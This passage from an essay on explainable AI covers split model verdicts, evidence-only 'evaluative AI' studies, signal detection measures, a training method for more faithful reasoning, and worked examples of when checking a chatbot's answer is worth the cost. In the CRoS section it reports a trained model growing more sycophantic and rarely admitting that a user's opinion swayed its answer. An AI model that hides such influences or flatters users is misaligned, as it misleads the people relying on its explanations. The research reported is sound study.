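| Disagreed | All three verdicts | 69.4% | 53.3% | 1.30 |

Seeing agreement made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while seeing disagreement had no effect. Participants got no feedback and no explanation of what disagreement meant, so they had little chance to learn how to use it. Disagreement may also be a better sign of error in a real system than it was here.

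The written explanations in this experiment raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, without clear evidence that they helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People given both explanations and split advice were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people given neither. In both groups, people were about 1.2 times as likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right as when it was wrong. The group given both did better because they followed the AI more often, and they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed it.

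The paper proposes showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users how reliable the system is in such cases. Reporting the reliability seems more important, because a user who knows only that "the photographs and specifications disagree" has to guess how much to trust the answer. If she also knows that "the system is right about half of the cars like this", she can decide whether to check. This would work only if the company had measured how often the system is right in such cases.

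### Giving evidence without a verdict

In evaluative AI, an approach proposed by the computer scientist Tim Miller, the system gives evidence for and against several options without recommending one, and the user decides. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which a system gives an answer and then argues for it.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether some of the words in each set of 16 shared a given theme. Some participants worked alone, some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation.

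They analysed the answers with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts and F the share of false ones, then:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0. Someone who accepts 50% and 16% also has a sensitivity of about 1, but her criterion is 0.5. She is equally good at telling real themes from false ones, but stricter about what she accepts.

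Showing people evidence without a recommendation didn't measurably improve their discernment, as neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Decisions took longer without a recommendation, at 48.5 seconds instead of 28.9. People who received recommendations had a lower criterion, meaning they demanded less evidence, while those who saw only evidence demanded about as much as people working alone. Greater knowledge of the task made people more sensitive but didn't affect their criterion.

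Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a "hidden bias". Whether it does harm depends on how strict people were at the start and how serious each kind of mistake is. These participants were very strict when working alone, with an estimated criterion of 1.16, and a plain recommendation lowered it by only 0.19. That change may be an improvement in a puzzle, where missing a theme is no worse than imagining one. But in a criminal investigation, accepting a false match could ruin someone's life, so a lower criterion would be a reason to leave out the AI's verdict.

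Evaluative AI had a clearer advantage in a trial with people reporting illegal content online, but only when the AI made mistakes. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports that the AI's errors lowered accuracy significantly less when people saw evidence for and against than when they saw a recommendation with an explanation. When the AI made no error, people shown only the evidence were right 82.0% of the time and took a median of about 236 seconds, compared with 86.7% and about 204 seconds for people shown a recommendation. Suppose, for illustration, that showing only the evidence raised accuracy by 20 points when the AI was wrong. It would then improve average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 19% of the time.

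### Training models to give truer reasons

The methods so far take the explanation's faithfulness as given. Developers can also try to improve it, and *CRoS* describes an attempt from October 2026. The method shuffles the lines of a model's written reasoning and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. If the answer is just as likely after shuffling, the written steps probably weren't contributing much. During training, the developers rewarded right answers, and gave a larger reward when the answer depended more on the order of the steps.

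Researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on two kinds of puzzle. On hint tests before training, the model acknowledged the hint in 20.2% of the answers that the hint influenced. The researchers' new method raised this to 34.0%, while ordinary training for right answers lowered it to 18.8%. On unfamiliar puzzles, the model got 46.8% right after the new method, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training. But when the hint was the user's own opinion, the model still acknowledged it only 13.0% of the time.

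The training also made the model more willing to follow hints. Its sycophancy score, averaged over the same four kinds of hint, rose from 10.6% to 21.8%, and it more often answered questions it should have declined. If the sycophancy score is roughly the share of answers that hints changed, hints changed about 8 answers in 100 without acknowledgment before training (10.6 × 0.798) and about 14 in 100 afterwards (21.8 × 0.660). This is a rough estimate because the two scores may come from different questions, but it shows how explanations can become more faithful on average while users meet more hidden influences.

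Depending on the written steps is also not the same as reporting every influence, as Levy and colleagues' program with the misleading printout illustrates.

A more modest aim is for the model to label the kind of explanation it gives. When a chatbot can't determine how it reached an answer, "here is an argument for this answer" is more accurate than "I concluded this because". The change takes almost no effort and fits Herrewijnen and colleagues' advice to treat these explanations as arguments. It would help users who need to know whether they are reading a report of the model's reasoning, for example to predict what it will do next.

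I doubt that putting the same label on every explanation would do much to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because the label would appear equally on both. A label that varies between answers could help more. For example, a search product could use its own records to check whether it retrieved a document before or after writing a statement, and mark the citation "found afterwards" where that applies, without relying on the model's account of itself. In Łajewska and Balog's experiment, truthful notes about missing sources changed many people's preferences, which suggests that users would respond to labels of this kind.

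### Two decisions, with the cost of checking

Suppose someone making pancakes has no buttermilk and asks a chatbot whether she can use yogurt instead. It says yes and explains why. She thinks such answers are right 90% of the time. Using the yogurt saves a 10-minute walk to the shop if the answer is right and wastes 20 minutes if it is wrong. Her reliance threshold is therefore 20 ÷ (10 + 20), or 67%. Since 90% is above that, she should use the yogurt.

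Even a perfect check could save her only 2 minutes on average, because it would prevent a 20-minute loss one time in ten. If she asked the chatbot again, the earlier figures for repeated answers imply that she would get a contradictory answer 7.5% of the time. Walking to the shop whenever that happened would save about 9 seconds on average, less than it takes to ask and read the reply. Asking for a case against yogurt, or testing whether the chatbot's chemistry was its real reason, would waste even more time. She should spend 20 seconds looking at a recipe she trusts if that would catch most mistakes, and otherwise start cooking without a check.

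Now suppose she has a cold and asks whether a supermarket remedy is safe with her prescription medicine. The chatbot says it is and gives a clear account of how the body processes both drugs. Suppose also that such answers are right 95% of the time. If a night's relief counts as a gain of 1 and a dangerous interaction as a loss of 200, the threshold is now 200 ÷ 201, or 99.5%. Since 95% is below that, she shouldn't take the remedy on the chatbot's word, however good the explanation is.

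If the user asks again and the chatbot repeats its answer, the probability that the answer is right rises only to about 96%. Changing the factor that the chatbot called decisive would show whether its explanation was faithful, but the drugs could interact even if it was faithful. To reach her threshold from 95%, the user needs a check with a likelihood ratio of more than 10.

The printed leaflet may be enough. Suppose it contains no warning for 98% of safe combinations and 4% of dangerous ones. If she reads it and finds no warning, the probability that the combination is safe rises to 99.8%. Approval from a pharmacist who approves 99% of safe combinations and 1% of dangerous ones would instead raise it to 99.9%.

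Both checks bring her above the threshold. Following the leaflet is worth 0.53 units on average, after allowing for the dangerous combinations it misses, and following the pharmacist is worth 0.84. Calling the pharmacist is therefore better unless the extra trouble outweighs the 0.31-unit difference, which is about a third of the value of a night's relief. If the pharmacy is closed, the leaflet is still better than the chatbot alone. If she can't find the leaflet either, she should go without the remedy until morning.
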